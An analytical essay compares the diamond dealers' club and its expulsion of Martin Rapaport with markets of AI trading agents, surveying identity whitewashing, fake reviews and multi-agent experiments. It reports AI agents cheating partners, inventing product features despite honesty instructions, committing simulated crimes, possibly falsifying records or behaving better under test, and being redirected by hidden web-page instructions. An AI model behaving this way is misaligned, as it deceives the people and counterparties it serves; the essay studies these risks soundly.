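The club's dispute with one of its members shows why such arrangements raise legal suspicion. In 1978 the diamond dealer Martin Rapaport began publishing a weekly list of the prices at which diamonds had sold at the club. Buyers wanted this information, but many dealers complained that his prices were too low. A Jewish religious court ordered him to stop and threatened to excommunicate him, and he received death threats.

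In December 1981, lawyers for unnamed dealers accused Rapaport of price-fixing before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law. The FTC found no evidence of a conspiracy and closed the case in June 1982. Rapaport then criticised diamond investment firms in a magazine, and the club's board expelled him under a rule against statements that reflected badly on members' integrity. He sued for readmission and $55 million.

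In 1984 the FTC began investigating whether the club's members had agreed to obstruct the publication of prices. The dispute ended with a settlement in early 1986. The club took Rapaport back, and later that year he became one of its directors.

Bernstein takes this as a sign that the industry's norms work only when they reflect information the market values. Richman is less reassured, and the history supports him. Rapaport won only after a lawsuit and a federal investigation. He also faced the same threats as a dealer who stole stones, including expulsion and loss of his religious community, although the club had not expelled him for breaking a contract.

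### Judging a boycott by its effects

Richman argues that courts should apply the rule of reason to such boycotts and count the weakness of legal enforcement in their favour. He compares three ways of organising the diamond trade:

| Who trades | Protects sellers who give credit | Open to outsiders | Strong reward for finding the best buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers who rely on courts | No | Yes | Yes |
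| Dealers who boycott cheats | Yes | No | Yes |
| One company and its employees | Yes | Yes | No |

Employees can handle diamonds safely if someone watches them closely. During the Second World War, refugees from Antwerp and Amsterdam set up small cutting workshops with local workers in Cuba and Mexico. Richman accepts that the trade could therefore survive without boycotts. But every stone is slightly different, and much of the profit comes from finding the buyer who values it most. He thinks independent dealers are better at finding that buyer than employees are, and that a club of nearly 2,000 members has enough competition to limit the harm from excluding others.

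Under Richman's test, the club could boycott a dealer who ignores an arbitration award for an unpaid debt, but not one who publishes prices, and it couldn't boycott anyone for moral reasons. In 1949, when more than 80 percent of members were refugees from the Low Countries or relatives of victims there, the club resolved to post the names of members who dealt in German goods. The US government took the club to court in 1952, and the club eventually decided not to contest the charge. Richman sympathizes with the members but thinks the boycott would still be illegal today.

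One argument for a strict rule is that competitors shouldn't police and judge each other. The Supreme Court complained that the fashion guild had set up its own tribunals and become an "extra-governmental agency". A strict rule is also easier to apply and gives businesses clearer warning. Under the rule of reason, a newcomer may go bankrupt before a court decides whether his exclusion was efficient. Clubs can also disguise their motives, as Rapaport's expulsion for insulting members suggests, and Richman accepts that courts may struggle to tell good exclusions from bad ones.

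His test seems most workable when a fair tribunal has found that someone owes a specific debt and the debtor hasn't paid. It is much riskier when a board can expel people for vague offences, or when the arbitrators do business with one of the parties. Doubts about the judges' fairness therefore also weaken the legal case for the boycott.

### Born with a good name

Most people shut out of the diamond trade have never broken a promise to a dealer. A newcomer needs a good reputation to get stones on credit, but the main way to earn one is to succeed in the trade. Dealers' children don't face this problem because they inherit their parents' reputations. An Indian exporter quoted in Richman's chapter said his firm had stayed small because he had no brother to send to Antwerp.

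Outsiders can face worse terms even if nobody dislikes them. Suppose two equally honest dealers each have future trade worth $90,000 today. One of them also cares about two children with the same prospects, which brings his total to $270,000. A seller who knows only this can safely trust him, but not the other dealer, with a $150,000 parcel.

Groups can sometimes enter a trade that is closed to individual outsiders. Palanpuri Jains, who can punish cheats through their own community, had about a tenth of New York's diamond market by 2009. Their success didn't help capable outsiders who lack such a community. Exclusion also hurts the industry, which can't recruit the best business graduates and is slow to adopt new ideas.

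Lee Benham, reviewing Richman's book for the Independent Institute, accepts that outsiders face formidable barriers but rejects monopoly as the explanation for Jewish dealers' success, because they were usually a small minority that faced discrimination and could not use the state or violence to keep rivals out. Like Richman, he credits the trust that lowered their trading costs. This is a good reply to the claim that they owed their position to force, but it doesn't show that the barriers were fair, since outsiders could not acquire the family and community ties behind that trust.

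So the ties that make the punishment strong also explain some of the unfairness. But they justify giving an outsider less credit, not excluding him. In the example, the second dealer could get the same parcel by leaving a $60,000 deposit, or he could start with smaller parcels or pay cash. If a club still refuses him on those terms, it is probably protecting its members from competition rather than theft.

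Deposits shut out poor people instead of people without the right relatives. Many of the trade's brokers could never have afforded one. Cheaper ways to identify stones might help both groups. Benham suggests that artificial intelligence could make it cheap to recognise individual diamonds, which would make stolen ones harder to sell. Dealers would then have less reason to care about a stranger's family or religion.

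## Do populations of AI agents meet the conditions?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a principal, here by negotiating, buying or selling. It has no family or religion for a cautious dealer to ask about. AI agents already buy data, computing power and other services online. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 million payments by AI agents on 16 blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. The payments totaled $6.1 million over 157 days, averaging about nine cents each.

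Hardly anyone would sue over nine cents, so a buyer needs another reason to expect the seller to deliver. AI agents meet some of the six conditions better than merchants did, but they meet the first very badly.

### Replaceable names

Traders on an open market identify an AI agent by an account or a cryptographic key, which its principal can abandon and replace. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) uses the standard term for this, whitewashing.

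In the earlier example, a trader chose between gaining 60 dinars by cheating and keeping future trade worth 90. Suppose instead that the trader is an AI agent whose principal can buy it a new name for 20 dinars and send it straight back to work. She keeps the future trade because the new name earns it. Cheating then costs her 20 dinars instead of 90, so she comes out 40 ahead and can do it again next season.

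Other traders can restore the threat by shunning newcomers for a while or by asking for a deposit.

| What happens after the AI agent cheats | Loss to the principal | Does a gain of 60 pay? |
|---|---|---|
| She can't replace the name | 90 dinars | No |
| A new name costs 20 and gets business at once | 20 dinars | Yes |
| A new name costs 20 and gets no business for six seasons | about 62 dinars | No |
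| A new name costs 20 and she forfeits a deposit of 40 | 60 dinars | No, but only just |

Both remedies also burden honest traders. Honest newcomers have to wait six seasons like everyone else. A deposit ties up money, and if that costs 5 percent a season, the AI agent loses 2 of the 10 dinars it earns. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this cost in its model, where a larger deposit deters cheating but also makes honest work less profitable.

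In practice, a name can cost far less than 20 dinars. ERC-8004, a public register for AI agents that opened on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, gives each agent an identity and lets customers leave feedback. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 identities on three blockchains by mid-May. Only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration and a working service. On Ethereum, people created nearly half of the identities in batches of up to 182.

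An owner can also transfer one of these identities to somebody else, so a cheat could buy a good reputation instead of earning it. A principal can also keep the name while replacing the model behind it. Firms can change their staff and keep their name too, but an AI agent can change completely overnight. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that older reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't deal with replaced code.

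The opposite problem arises when many AI agents run the same model. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish a model from an instance, which is the model working for one user, with its own history and tools. If each instance has its own record, a thousand nearly identical traders all start with no record. But if they share one, a user who tells an instance to cheat damages the reputation of everyone else who uses the model.

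### Instant news, much of it fake

A public ledger can show a payment or a complaint to everyone almost at once, without the delay of news carried by ship, but buyers also have to believe what they read.

Traders mostly shouldn't trust the reviews of AI agents on the ERC-8004 register. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fakery in 59 to 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. When they removed those reviewers' feedback, 87 percent of the rated agents on the Base blockchain had no feedback left. The typical fee for posting a review was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The register stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can open another account and review from there. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. It works equally well for damaging a competitor's reputation with false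 bad reviews.

Ramji and colleagues, who work for the payments company Circle, tried to fix this by rating sellers from payments instead of reviews. Their method starts with a buyer's existing trusted links to sellers and other buyers, then follows payments outward from there. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 percent of those buyers' total spending and was around 23 times harder than fooling a standard method that relies on the choices of similar buyers. The merchant in Fustat did something similar when he asked contacts he already trusted about a man in Palermo. But a payment shows only that somebody bought something, which is weaker evidence than a letter saying the goods arrived in good condition.

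A buyer can't tell from a rating, even an accurate one, how much to risk. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an AI agent that turns a score directly into a payment decision may risk any amount of money, because the score sets no limit.

The records that AI agents produce about their own work may also be unreliable. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, raises the question of whether such records accurately show what the AI agent did. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, worry that AI agents might erase or falsify their records. They cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which traders can manipulate their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived traders but sometimes survives among traders with a medium lifespan.

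### Telling a cheat from a mistake

AI agents can read long contracts quickly, so rules as detailed as the cotton merchants' would be little burden to them. The open register has no such rules. Reviewers choose their own labels for what a score measures, such as uptime or success rate, so an average of the scores means very little.

Failures are also hard to interpret. An AI agent may deliver bad work because its model generated false information, or because a stranger hid instructions in a web page the agent read. If the record shows only successes and failures, both look like cheating. As in Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model, this confusion matters most when the temptation to cheat is large.

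One remedy is to hold payment until someone has checked the work. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, under which the client locks up the payment and an evaluator decides whether to release or refund it. The evaluator needs to be competent and neutral, which New York's diamond dealers found hard to guarantee.

Contracts leave gaps, and people fill them with shared norms, as Macaulay's manufacturers did. Hadfield and Koh ask how anyone could build AI agents that do the same.

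### Two hundred thefts at once

Fast communication should make the loss of future trade a stronger deterrent. Suppose an AI agent deals with 100 partners in turn and could steal 0.6 dinars from each. If the first victim's complaint reaches the others immediately, stealing 0.6 dinars puts future trade worth 90 dinars at risk, so honesty is much more profitable.

But software doesn't have to deal with its partners one at a time. If the AI agent deals with 200 of them at once, it can cheat them out of 120 dinars before anyone complains, which is more than it would lose. Every victim who checked its record just beforehand would have found nothing wrong. Capping the total value it can hold at one time would help more here than spreading news of cheating faster.

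Gatta and colleagues add that a good reputation attracts business, so the most trusted AI agents can also steal the most. Some AI agents have no future trade to lose, because their principals create them for one task and then delete them.

### Entry, exit and refusal

Whether a market meets the condition of high exit cost and controlled entry depends on who runs it. Anyone can join an open register for a small fee and leave without losing much. The operator of a closed platform can demand business documents, keep a permanent history and exclude people, much like the diamond club. A principal expelled from a large platform may lose most of her customers.

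Vetting is reliable only if the vetters do it properly. Chan and colleagues mention TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

AI agents could be better than merchants at punishing cheats. A principal can program her agent to check every seller's record and refuse anyone with an unpaid judgment, with no exceptions for old friends. But like Greif's merchants, she has less reason to refuse a good deal from a cheat if she expects others to accept it. A platform can solve this problem by blocking the cheat for everyone.

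Shared models make it easier for many agents to refuse to deal with a trader at once, but they also make such refusals more dangerous. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one AI agent may make the same mistakes at the same time. If thousands of buyers use a model that misreads an honest seller's record, the seller could quickly lose them all.

### Who bears the loss

An AI agent, unlike an overseas agent, may lose nothing when others refuse to deal with it, but its principal loses the trade. That loss can still deter cheating, because the principal chose the AI agent, wrote its instructions and can replace it.

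Community enforcement works here only if an agent's record follows the person who runs it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends binding each AI agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. Suppose a woman runs five agents, each with future trade worth 90 dinars. If one commits fraud and the customers of all five leave, she loses 450 dinars, and she can no longer avoid the loss by renaming the agent that cheated.

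This solves the problem if she could have prevented the fraud, wants to stay in business and can't easily replace her own name. A person who sets up a new company for each AI agent escapes it. It also doesn't help a principal whose own AI agent works against her. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, imagines a supplier buying the AI agent that a company uses to compare suppliers. The supplier keeps the agent's name and software but nudges it towards the supplier's own products, which leaves the company with a problem close to the one the merchant had with his agent in Palermo.

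It can also be unfair, because she may suffer for a fault in a model that somebody else built. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or control, and that a principal is normally liable only for what an agent had real or apparent authority to do. The limits of that authority are hard to determine if the instruction was "go make $1 million". They also discuss letting AI agents own assets and be sued in their own names. The sanction would then fall on those assets, much like a deposit, and would deter cheating only if somebody who controls the AI agent cared about losing them.

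### Reputation, shared infrastructure or closed groups

Some researchers expect AI agents to rely on reputation for much of the enforcement of their promises. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as a valuable asset that traders can put up as collateral even in brief encounters. Ramji and colleagues try to make this practical with their ratings. This view is most convincing for very small payments, where more elaborate enforcement would cost more than the trade is worth.

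Others want infrastructure or law that ties AI agents to accountable people. Chan and colleagues compare this to licence plates, which connect a car to its driver. An intermediary could hold the person's identity and release it only when someone has been harmed. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose signed digital credentials. A marketplace could certify that a seller had completed a deal, and later buyers who trusted the marketplace could check the signature. Regulators could revoke credentials, and the law might ban trade with unregistered AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues for registration from the start, because an AI agent that registers late has no record of who authorised its earlier acts.

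The main objection is privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives the example of a woman who asks an AI agent for a cheap flight to a job interview. The flight has to suit her medical condition, and she doesn't want her employer to know about the trip. If different services could link her requests, they would learn far more about her than which airline sites she visited.

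A third possibility is that trade ends up inside closed groups of vetted AI agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that some agents may need licences or be restricted to approved platforms. Card companies already run their own schemes. *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), by Andrew Shikiar, head of the login-standards body FIDO Alliance, describes one of them, Mastercard's Agent Pay. Closed groups meet the conditions for identity, entry and exit most easily. Sine, an executive at GoDaddy, fears they would become "private silos" that favour the owner's preferred merchants. He has an interest in the outcome, because GoDaddy sells internet domain names and helped develop an open alternative. But the diamond club's expulsion of Martin Rapaport, who had published prices, suggests the worry is reasonable.

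### Standards in late 2026

In April 2026 a group at the W3C, which sets standards for the web, noted that there was no agreed way to verify an AI agent's identity or who controls it before dealing with it. Several organisations are working on this.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes that each AI agent have exactly one identifier and prove control of it with short-lived credentials. A user would have to delegate authority to the agent explicitly. A working group has since adopted the draft, according to the IETF's page on it. The proposal would make AI agents harder to impersonate, but it would not by itself stop a principal from retiring one identifier and getting another.

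Work on tracing who authorised what is at an earlier stage. Kühlewind (2026) requested an IETF session on it in May, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The request's history shows that the IETF declined in July, but Flanagan reports that a session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco.

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 23 June that it intended to launch the Agent Name Service, which was one of its projects by November. The service extends the system that connects names like wikipedia.org to the right computers. Others could use it to check whom an AI agent represents, what it may do and whether its code has changed, which would help with the problem of new models operating under old names. Domain names are cheap to replace, but the service also supports identifiers for legal entities, which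 are harder to replace.

A day later, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) described a standard for recording what AI agents agreed. AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains how it works:

1. Before committing, the AI agent retrieves the terms and checks them against a "fingerprint", a code computed from the exact text.
2. If it goes ahead, the payment record includes the fingerprint.
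3. Each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, either side can recompute the code from its copy and compare it with the one in the payment record.

If one side altered a word, the codes would not match. The diamond dealers' sealed envelopes served a similar purpose. The terms can also name the governing law and a way to settle disputes. But AAA says the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable, and its podcast page *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that it does not solve the problem of model mistakes or settle questions about an AI agent's authority.

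### The principal can usually be sued

Most AI agents work for people or companies that can be taken to court, so they seldom trade wholly without law. AAA notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model for American state laws, allows for contracts between electronic agents even if no person reviewed the terms. When AI agents keep their promises, their principals' fear of a lawsuit may therefore be part of the reason, as it may have been for Macaulay's manufacturers.

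That fear has limits. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, so it is uncertain who pays when one exceeds its instructions. On an open register, the victim may not know whom to sue. For small payments, a lawsuit makes no sense even if the law is clear and the seller's address is known. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* documentation says that resolving disputes afterwards is uneconomic for large numbers of low-value trades, and suggests checking the delivery before the payment settles or at about the same time.

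## What experiments with trading AI agents show

Nobody will sue over nine cents, so AI agents that trade in such amounts need some other reason to keep their promises. Researchers have begun to test alternatives to lawsuits by letting AI agents deal with each other under different rules. Most of these experiments are simulations in which nobody loses real money, and the researchers usually assign the agents' goals.

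### A barter market under eight sets of rules

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market of 18 AI agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produces one of three goods. It loses 1 point for each unit it makes and earns 3 points for each unit of the other two goods it consumes. An agent that makes two units gains 4 points if it swaps each for a unit of another good and consumes what it receives, but loses points if it can't trade them.

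The agents barter with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Under its written instructions (the prompt), it owes the others no loyalty and should maximise its own points. Every agent can look up how its past partners behaved and post messages to the whole market, so bilateral reputation and gossip are possible under every set of rules.

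Under one set of rules, the agents could only talk. Each of the other seven added something:

- **Reputation score.** Everyone can see each agent's score, which starts at 1. After a trade, the new score is nine tenths of the old one, plus a tenth if the trade succeeded. An agent that cheats ten times running falls to about 0.35.
- **Contracts.** Two agents can sign an agreement, and whoever breaks it pays the other 6 points.
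- **Sanctions.** An agent can anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 points away from another.
- **Complaints court.** Filing a complaint costs 1 point. A guilty agent pays 5 points and the victim receives 3, while a false complaint costs the filer another 2.
- **Mediator.** The agents vote at the start on how the mediator will work. If both sides hand a trade over to it, neither can cheat.
- **Regulator.** An automatic monitor warns, fines and finally suspends agents that cheat too often or do too little business.
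- **Changing partners.** Agents can drop a neighbour and ask for a new one, with reputation scores to guide them.

Each market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, Ng and Shen began adding traders that always cheated, and by the last 50 rounds these made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows the average points an honest agent earned.

| Rules | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 added cheats | All 200 rounds |
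|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator charged nothing, so an agent that meant to deliver had no reason to avoid it. Agents used it for 57.8 percent of their trades. Ng and Shen suggest that the mediator also kept agents honest in their other trades, because an agent that distrusted its partner could use it instead.

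But this mediator had an easy job, because every unit of a good was identical and the simulation moved the goods. The cotton merchants' arbitrators had to decide whether a bale was bad and whose fault it was, and a mediator between real AI agents would face similar questions.

The reputation score did worse than talk alone, perhaps because agents already had their own records of past partners, and a newly arrived cheat would have started with a perfect score. Scores seem to have been more useful when agents could act on them by changing partners.

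### Why agents left punishment to others

An agent loses a point when it sanctions a cheat, while any benefit goes to everyone who later meets that cheat. Ng and Shen say this is why sanctions ranked last. Greif's merchants did not have this problem, because turning away a known cheat saved them money.

The added cheats also followed a fixed script, so punishment could not change their behavior. This made sanctions even less worthwhile, and it means the later rounds can't show whether sanctions would deter cheats who respond to them.

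The complaints court should have been more attractive, because a victim who won came out 2 points ahead. But Ng and Shen report that cheats rarely faced a case, and they think the filing fee and the fine for false complaints put agents off.

These explanations don't fully account for the results. In the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, agents with sanctions and a court were already far behind agents that could only talk. If they had just ignored the sanctions and the court, they should have earned about as much. Honest agents may have punished each other, or the extra options may have distracted them from trading.

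Chance may also have played a part, since Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once. In a later test of the mediator, they replaced the scripted cheats with AI agents told to sabotage the market. With the first version of the saboteurs' prompt, honest agents earned 14 percent more than before. Ng and Shen attribute this gain to the clumsy saboteurs giving the others more partners to trade with, but it is nearly as large as the mediator's 15 percent lead over changing partners. Luck is less likely to explain the gap between first and last place, because the mediator's market earned more than twice as much as the last-place market.

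### Contracts that worked and contracts that didn't

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested some of the same institutions in four simple games and found that contracts worked best. They used six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told each to maximise its own points. In their prisoner's dilemma, two honest players get 2 points each and two cheats get 1 each. If only one player cheats, it gets 3 and its victim gets nothing.

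The next table gives results across all four games, on a scale from 0 percent (what players would earn if everyone cheated) to 100 percent (what they would earn if everyone cooperated).

| Institution | Share of the gain from full cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with the histories of past partners too | 23% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own history | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
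| Mediator | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

The difference from Ng and Shen's result probably comes from how much work a contract took. In CoopEval, the players voted on one proposed contract before they played. In the barter market, each pair had to draft and sign its own. Agents there drafted 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 of them and left 725 unanswered. They broke 708 of the 3,330 that fell due. With contracts available, agents made 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. They still earned almost as much, so they must have gained more from each trade.

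Reputation did badly in CoopEval even though the incentives favoured it. Players met a new partner each round and could see what that partner had done in the last three rounds. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, which works like a discount factor of 0.8. Cheating an honest partner in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point, but if later partners all respond by cheating, the player loses 1 point a round, for an expected total of 4 points.

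The AI agents punished partners that had cheated in the previous round by cheating them 80 to 100 percent of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. A good reputation therefore brought an agent very little benefit, so agents had little reason to protect one.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. Cooperation rose to about 99 or 100 percent under contracts, mediators and repeated play. They could not run this test for reputation, because partners change at random in that setup, so pairs of models can't be compared directly.

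### When gossip keeps AI agents honest

Gossip worked much better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, February 2026), which tested eight models in a game where one player can give up a small amount so that its partner gains a larger one. No two players meet twice, so a player that helps can be helped in return only by someone else. Without gossip, agents running six of the eight models never helped.

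The researchers then had each recipient post a public message about how its partner had behaved, in one of five tones from praise to criticism. Agents now helped between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode went from never helping to always helping. The researchers also added two cheats that praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the models, the other agents still earned more than the cheats.

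The gossiping agents could punish a selfish partner for free, because a player that refused to help kept the money it would have spent. Reporting was also free, and the software prompted every recipient for a message. In Ng and Shen's market, by contrast, a sanction and a complaint each cost a point.

The messages also included a judgment of whether a player had behaved well or badly. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a 1 or 0 without saying which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Even after the researchers explained the code, several models did worse than with full messages. CoopEval's players saw only lists of past moves and had to work out for themselves who had behaved badly. In both studies, players in the prisoner's dilemma could punish others without lowering their own payoff, so the lack of judgments may be why reputation did so much worse in CoopEval. But the two studies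 used different games and mostly different models, and future rounds counted for less in CoopEval.

Gossip also works only if the agents care about the future. Zhu and colleagues prove that it can support cooperation if the discount factor, the weight agents give to future payoffs, is at least the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the helper loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough. Their main experiments used 0.99, which is very favourable to cooperation.

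When the agents knew which round would be the last, most of the reasoning models refused to help, even when agents could gossip about each other. Players have no reason to protect their reputations in the last round. They can all foresee this, so they have no reason to protect them in the round before either, and so on back to the start. Some chat models kept helping, which was generous but not in their interest.

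### Buyers who went back to dishonest sellers

A known last round may also help explain why buyers failed to punish fraud in a March 2026 experiment. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had four buyers and four sellers, all running GPT-5.1, trade for 16 rounds. The market works like a car repair shop. A buyer has either a small problem or a big one, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap repair costs the seller $2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs $6 and fixes both. A buyer gets $10 if the repair works, nothing if it doesn't, and $1.60 if it chooses not to trade.

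A seller could cheat by doing the cheap repair on a big problem. The buyer would find out, because repairs failed only when the seller had cheated. In half of the markets, the buyer could recognise that seller in later rounds. Buyers never learned how a seller had treated other buyers, so only bilateral reputation was possible.

When Erlei and Meub told sellers to maximise their own earnings, the sellers gave almost every big problem the cheap repair, and buyers kept coming back. Over the 16 rounds, the four buyers together earned $55 when they could recognise sellers and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned about $102 by not trading. Erlei and Meub conclude that buyers looked mainly at the price and gave little thought to how much the seller could gain by cheating them.

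Reputation had some effect on sellers with no stated goal. These sellers cheated on 87 percent of big problems when buyers could recognise them, and on almost 100 percent when buyers couldn't. In an earlier experiment with people, the figures were 64 and 73 percent. Reputation reduced this kind of fraud by a similar amount in both experiments, but the AI agents cheated more often than people with or without it.

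This result is consistent with the gossip study, because the buyers couldn't warn each other and a selfish seller has little reason to build a good reputation when the game has a known last round. It also shows that an AI agent can fail to act on clear evidence of fraud.

Sellers can also fail to connect a penalty with what they did. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write product listings for a simulated marketplace. When the agents faced competition, they invented features in 63 to 80 percent of listings, although their prompt told them to be honest. The platform couldn't check the claims and saw only how many buyers complained, and some of those complaints were mistaken.

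The researchers designed a penalty that applies only when more than about 7.5 percent of buyers complain, to protect honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Above that level, a seller's rating falls in proportion to the excess. The penalty is 4.6 times as heavy for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with the lowest rating, because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less.

Sellers made up far fewer features once lying reduced their sales, but they needed a reminder. After a seller's rating fell, the software added a note telling the seller to reconsider what it might have done to cause the drop. Simply stating the rating rule in the prompt did not lead sellers to correct themselves in the same way.

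### Certain proof and an unchanged offender

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studies punishment in CoordX World, a simulated town. The simulation is about crime rather than trade, but it raises the same question of whether better evidence makes a threat more effective. The town's ten AI agents, all running a Grok model from xAI, could work, talk and vote, but also steal, intimidate, punch and burn down buildings.

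In an experiment published in November, victims could report a crime from anywhere in town. Some runs relied on witnesses to prove the crime, while in others every action left a signed entry in a shared record. The record proved 36 of 39 reports (92 percent), and witnesses proved 21 of 50 (42 percent).

Most of that gap was built into the experiment. The researchers set the witnesses' chance of success from Australian figures on how often police take legal action over each type of crime, while the record proved every report that matched a real crime. The number of crimes the agents committed is more informative. They committed 118 with the record and 154 with witnesses, and fewer with the record in four of five pairs of runs. But agents in the record runs also read in their prompt that a reported crime is "always proven", and that statement alone may have deterred them.

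Agents kept committing crimes after they were punished, and the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one hour of simulated time. This pattern comes mostly from one agent, Anchor, which committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. Anchor had been prompted to "manufacture productive conflict". Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

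Punishment was too rare to outweigh the gains from crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly calculate that an agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points even if every report was proven. They would have had to report more than 38 percent of crimes for the expected loss to exceed the gain. A purely rational agent might therefore have behaved much like Anchor, so Anchor's behavior is weak evidence that AI agents ignore punishment.

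The experiment used only one model, and one offender whose prompt encouraged conflict dominated the results. The authors also designed the record system they tested. They registered their plans in advance and published every run, which reduces the risk of selective reporting but doesn't show that the results apply to other agents.

Another of their experiments divided the agents between three organisations. One of them, the host, ran the town's central log and judged the reports. When the host was honest, the system blocked every attempted crime. The researchers then scripted the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. When the other organisations checked every log entry themselves, the same tricks failed.

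This outcome follows from the design, but it illustrates how much traders depend on the honesty of a private judge. The agents' response was less predictable. They kept filing complaints that never succeeded, and none proposed expelling an agent from the host's organisation, although they could have. By contrast, New York's diamond dealers resigned when they stopped trusting their arbitrators.

### Colleagues trading through AI agents

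In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on behalf of the company's employees. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and had its model Claude interview each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents haggled in a workplace chat channel without consulting anyone and agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for things like a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

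The commitment problem hardly arose. Buyers couldn't refuse to pay, because Anthropic settled the accounts by adjusting each person's gift card afterwards. A seller who failed to bring a promised snowboard would have had to explain himself or herself to a colleague. One participant told Claude that the market would be full of coworkers, so it was important that they think of him as nice. These traders had persistent identities and much to lose before trading began. The experiment shows that AI agents can find and agree on deals that people will honour, but it doesn't show how they would treat strangers.

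Anthropic's experiment also showed that people with weaker agents got worse deals, which reputation would be unlikely to correct. In parallel markets, some people had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Nobody had cheated the people with Haiku, and traders who don't notice a bad deal won't complain about it or look for someone better.

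A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had AI agents trade books on behalf of employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat with an employee, an agent's ranking of the books matched the employee's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic attributed the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents didn't know about the employees, rather than to how the agents traded.

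### How far prompted motives can take us

The simulations can't show how often deployed AI agents will cheat, because researchers chose most of the agents' motives. In Erlei and Meub's market, sellers told to care only about fairness cheated on at most 5 percent of big problems, while those told to care only about their own earnings cheated on nearly all of them. The sentence in the prompt that set the motive affected cheating far more than reputation did.

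Sellers with no stated goal cheated almost as much as the selfish ones, and their behavior is better evidence of what the model does by default. But their prompt told them to stay in character and find a strategy for the game. An AI agent may treat cheating as a legitimate move in a game and still refuse to defraud a real customer. It may also behave better in a test than in real transactions.

Prompts don't always matter this much. Some people in Project Deal asked their agents to bargain aggressively, and Anthropic found no clear effect on prices or sales once it controlled for their asking prices. Instructions about bargaining style may matter less than instructions about whose interests count, but the two experiments are too different to be sure.

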